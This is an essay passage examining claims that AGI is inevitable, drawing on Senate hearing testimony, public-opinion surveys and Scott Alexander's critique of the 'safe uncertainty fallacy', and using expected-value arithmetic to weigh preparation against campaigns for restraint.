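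William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third. Leach presents such agreement as a sign of the industry's influence, but Booker can't have taken the phrase from Dally's testimony.

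The clearest example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, and he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. This is a strange reason for a legislator to give, because Congress could have made rules and paid people to enforce them. He was treating something he and his colleagues could influence as if it were outside their control.

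Leach concludes that the "logic of inevitability" led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI down. But Blumenthal may only have been predicting what companies and Congress would do, and he was right that no pause would follow. Leach also overstates the case in writing that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. At the first hearing, Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to do so, which Congress did not create. Blumenthal therefore sought strict rules despite his doubts about a pause, though those doubts may have affected which rules he thought worth proposing.

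Leach finds a contradiction in the testimony of industry witnesses, who describe AI as unstoppable but warn that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims could be true if the first is about the world and the second is about the United States. If the argument about competition is right, strict American rules might move AI development to other countries without ending it.

Leach chose early hearings because the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, before investment, equipment and habits make their choices hard to reverse. If Winner is right, a mistaken belief that nothing can be done does the most harm at that early stage.

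### What surveys have measured

Speeches can't show whether belief in inevitability makes people less willing to support regulation. A senator might oppose a pause because he thinks AI is unstoppable, or call AI unstoppable because he already opposes a pause. No published survey or experiment appears to have tested this directly. The closest studies measure other beliefs:

- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems.
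- *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a German survey from 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the existing rules were adequate.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began by asking people whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others.

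Someone could find AI's consequences very unpredictable and still be sure that AGI is coming, so the question about predictability is no substitute for one about inevitability.

Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment in which they randomly assign people to read either that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does or that it will probably arrive unless governments stop it, then ask both groups about a treaty. With 550 people in each group, a difference of about six percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. People who read that nothing can stop AGI might give up on a treaty, or they might be so alarmed that they demand one.

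### Forecasts that serve the forecaster

The AI Now Institute writes that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability", which helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse not to act. O'Sullivan goes further and argues that the fundamental question is who benefits from making people believe AGI is coming, not whether it is.

Whether a speaker benefits from a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain has an interest in being believed, but it may still rain. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that an executive would call AGI inevitable if it were, and a 90 per cent chance if it were not. A listener who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AGI was inevitable should move only to about 51 per cent after hearing the executive say so. The statement is very weak evidence, so the listener has to rely on other evidence,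 such as tests of the models and the record of earlier forecasts.

The accusation also doesn't fit everyone who expects AGI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. That year, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified at the Senate hearings, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell supported the pause even though he saw a strong financial incentive to build AGI. He told the senators that it would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called that value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

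The AI Now Institute replies that people who warn of catastrophe have also helped the industry by making AI sound extremely powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. That may well be true, but a warning can help the companies it criticises and still be correct.

### "We cannot know, so it will be fine"

People who think of AGI as only hypothetical can make the opposite mistake. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes it as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He adds that people had long reasoned this way about when AI would arrive, treating "I have no idea when" as if it meant "not soon".

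Alexander was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that people were right to go ahead anyway. Cowen regarded human extinction through AI as one distant possibility among many. Alexander considers three ways to turn this into an argument for not worrying, and imagines applying each to a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

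One argument is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so people should assume that this one won't. But nobody has a record of encounters with alien starships, or of building machines more intelligent than people. Alexander points out that someone could choose a different comparison, such as the times when a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor. Another argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1 per cent. This assumes that all the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking of other harmless reasons for the aliens to visit. The last argument is that people are free to ignore anything unproven. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. They also had no evidence that it couldn't,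 and the virus did turn out to spread between people.

Alexander's own rule for complete uncertainty has a similar weakness. He thinks someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But if bloxors could be greeblic, mauve or noisy, and exactly one of these, the same reasoning gives each possibility a probability of one third. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as it did with the starship. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't support any particular probability, and concluding "it will be a disaster" from "we cannot know" would be equally unjustified.

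A better argument for Cowen is that humanity would have lost a great deal by giving up fire or printing, so it might also lose a great deal by giving up AI. This compares the losses from two choices, as a decision requires, but it works only with some estimate of how likely each outcome is.

### When preparation pays

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50 if AGI arrives in the period that the preparation covers. If the probability of that is p, the expected loss without preparation is 50p, so preparing is worthwhile when p is above 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, preparing costs 1 and avoids an expected loss of 5. Someone who thinks that AGI will probably never exist should therefore still prepare, unless they are at least 98 per cent sure that it won't arrive in that period.

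Few people who call AGI hypothetical claim to be that sure. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. "Unlikely" might easily mean 10 or 20 per cent, and other methods could succeed. Strong skeptics such as Boden and Acemoglu can reasonably decline to give a long-range forecast, but a government still has to decide whether to act. If it does nothing, it implicitly treats the probability as below 2 per cent.

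If preparation has only a one in five chance of working, it avoids an expected loss of 10 instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The decision also depends on whether people can wait. Suppose postponing a lasting preparation for a year saves 0.05, perhaps in interest on the money. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of AGI arriving in that year is below 0.1 per cent, or if there will be enough warning to prepare later.

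Preparation could also make AGI more likely, as the AI Now Institute's complaint about people who warn of catastrophe suggests. For example, research on controlling AI might make the models more useful and attract more investment. Suppose that AGI is initially 10 per cent likely, and that preparing costs 1 and reduces the loss from AGI from 50 to 30. The expected loss is 5 without preparation, and the total with it is 1 + (0.10 × 30) = 4. But if preparing also raises the probability of AGI to 18 per cent, the total is 6.4, which is worse than not preparing. In this example, preparing is better only if the probability stays below about 13 per cent.

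This arithmetic is most useful for ordinary measures, such as protecting models from theft, training independent evaluators and planning support for people who lose their jobs. It becomes unreliable when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A one in a billion chance of losing 50 billion also gives an expected loss of 50, but nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Most published forecasts for AGI are far above 2 per cent, so the case for modest preparation doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities.

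### When restraint pays

The value of preparing for AGI depends on how likely it is, while the value of restraint depends on how much anyone could lower that likelihood. If AGI would cause a net loss of 50 and a campaign against it costs 2, the campaign is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of AGI by more than 4 percentage points. In the earlier treaty example, a determined campaign lowered the probability from 91 to 76 per cent, which avoids an expected loss of about 7.5.

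The table applies both calculations to four beliefs, treating each choice separately.

| Belief about AGI | Probability | Reduction a campaign could achieve | Prepare, at a cost of 1? | Campaign, at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prevent it | 99% | None | Yes | No |
| Likely but preventable | 91% | 15 points | Yes | Yes |
| An open hypothesis | 10% | 5 points | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
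| Mere speculation | 1% | At most 1 point | No | No |

A person who believes that nobody can prevent AGI will reject every campaign to prevent it, however cheap the campaign or terrible the loss, because they expect it to have no effect on the probability of AGI. That person may well work hard on safety, a combination that Wang criticised. The belief would be reasonable if it rested on evidence that a treaty would fail or that no government would sign one, but people often mistakenly infer it from the high probability of AGI alone.

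Someone who dismisses AGI as speculation would also decide against a campaign, but for a different reason. If AGI is only 1 per cent likely, even a perfect ban can lower the probability by just one percentage point, which isn't worth the campaign's cost of 2. A senator who thinks AGI is unstoppable and one who thinks it is a fantasy could therefore both vote against the same treaty.

Being able to prevent AGI isn't enough reason to do so, because a ban would also give up whatever good AGI might do. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent. Suppose AGI has a one-third chance of causing a loss of 210 and a two-thirds chance of bringing a gain of 30. The average result is a loss of 50, as in the table. If the gain were 135 instead, the average would be a gain of 20, and stopping AGI would be a mistake even if it were easy. So people who agree on the probability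 of AGI and on how well a treaty would work may still disagree about whether to sign one.

Beliefs about whether AGI can be prevented can also be self-fulfilling. A treaty to prevent it may work only if all the leading countries join, and each may join only if it expects the others to. If they all think the treaty is hopeless, none will sign and it will fail. But confidence alone would not make it succeed, because some signatories might cheat.
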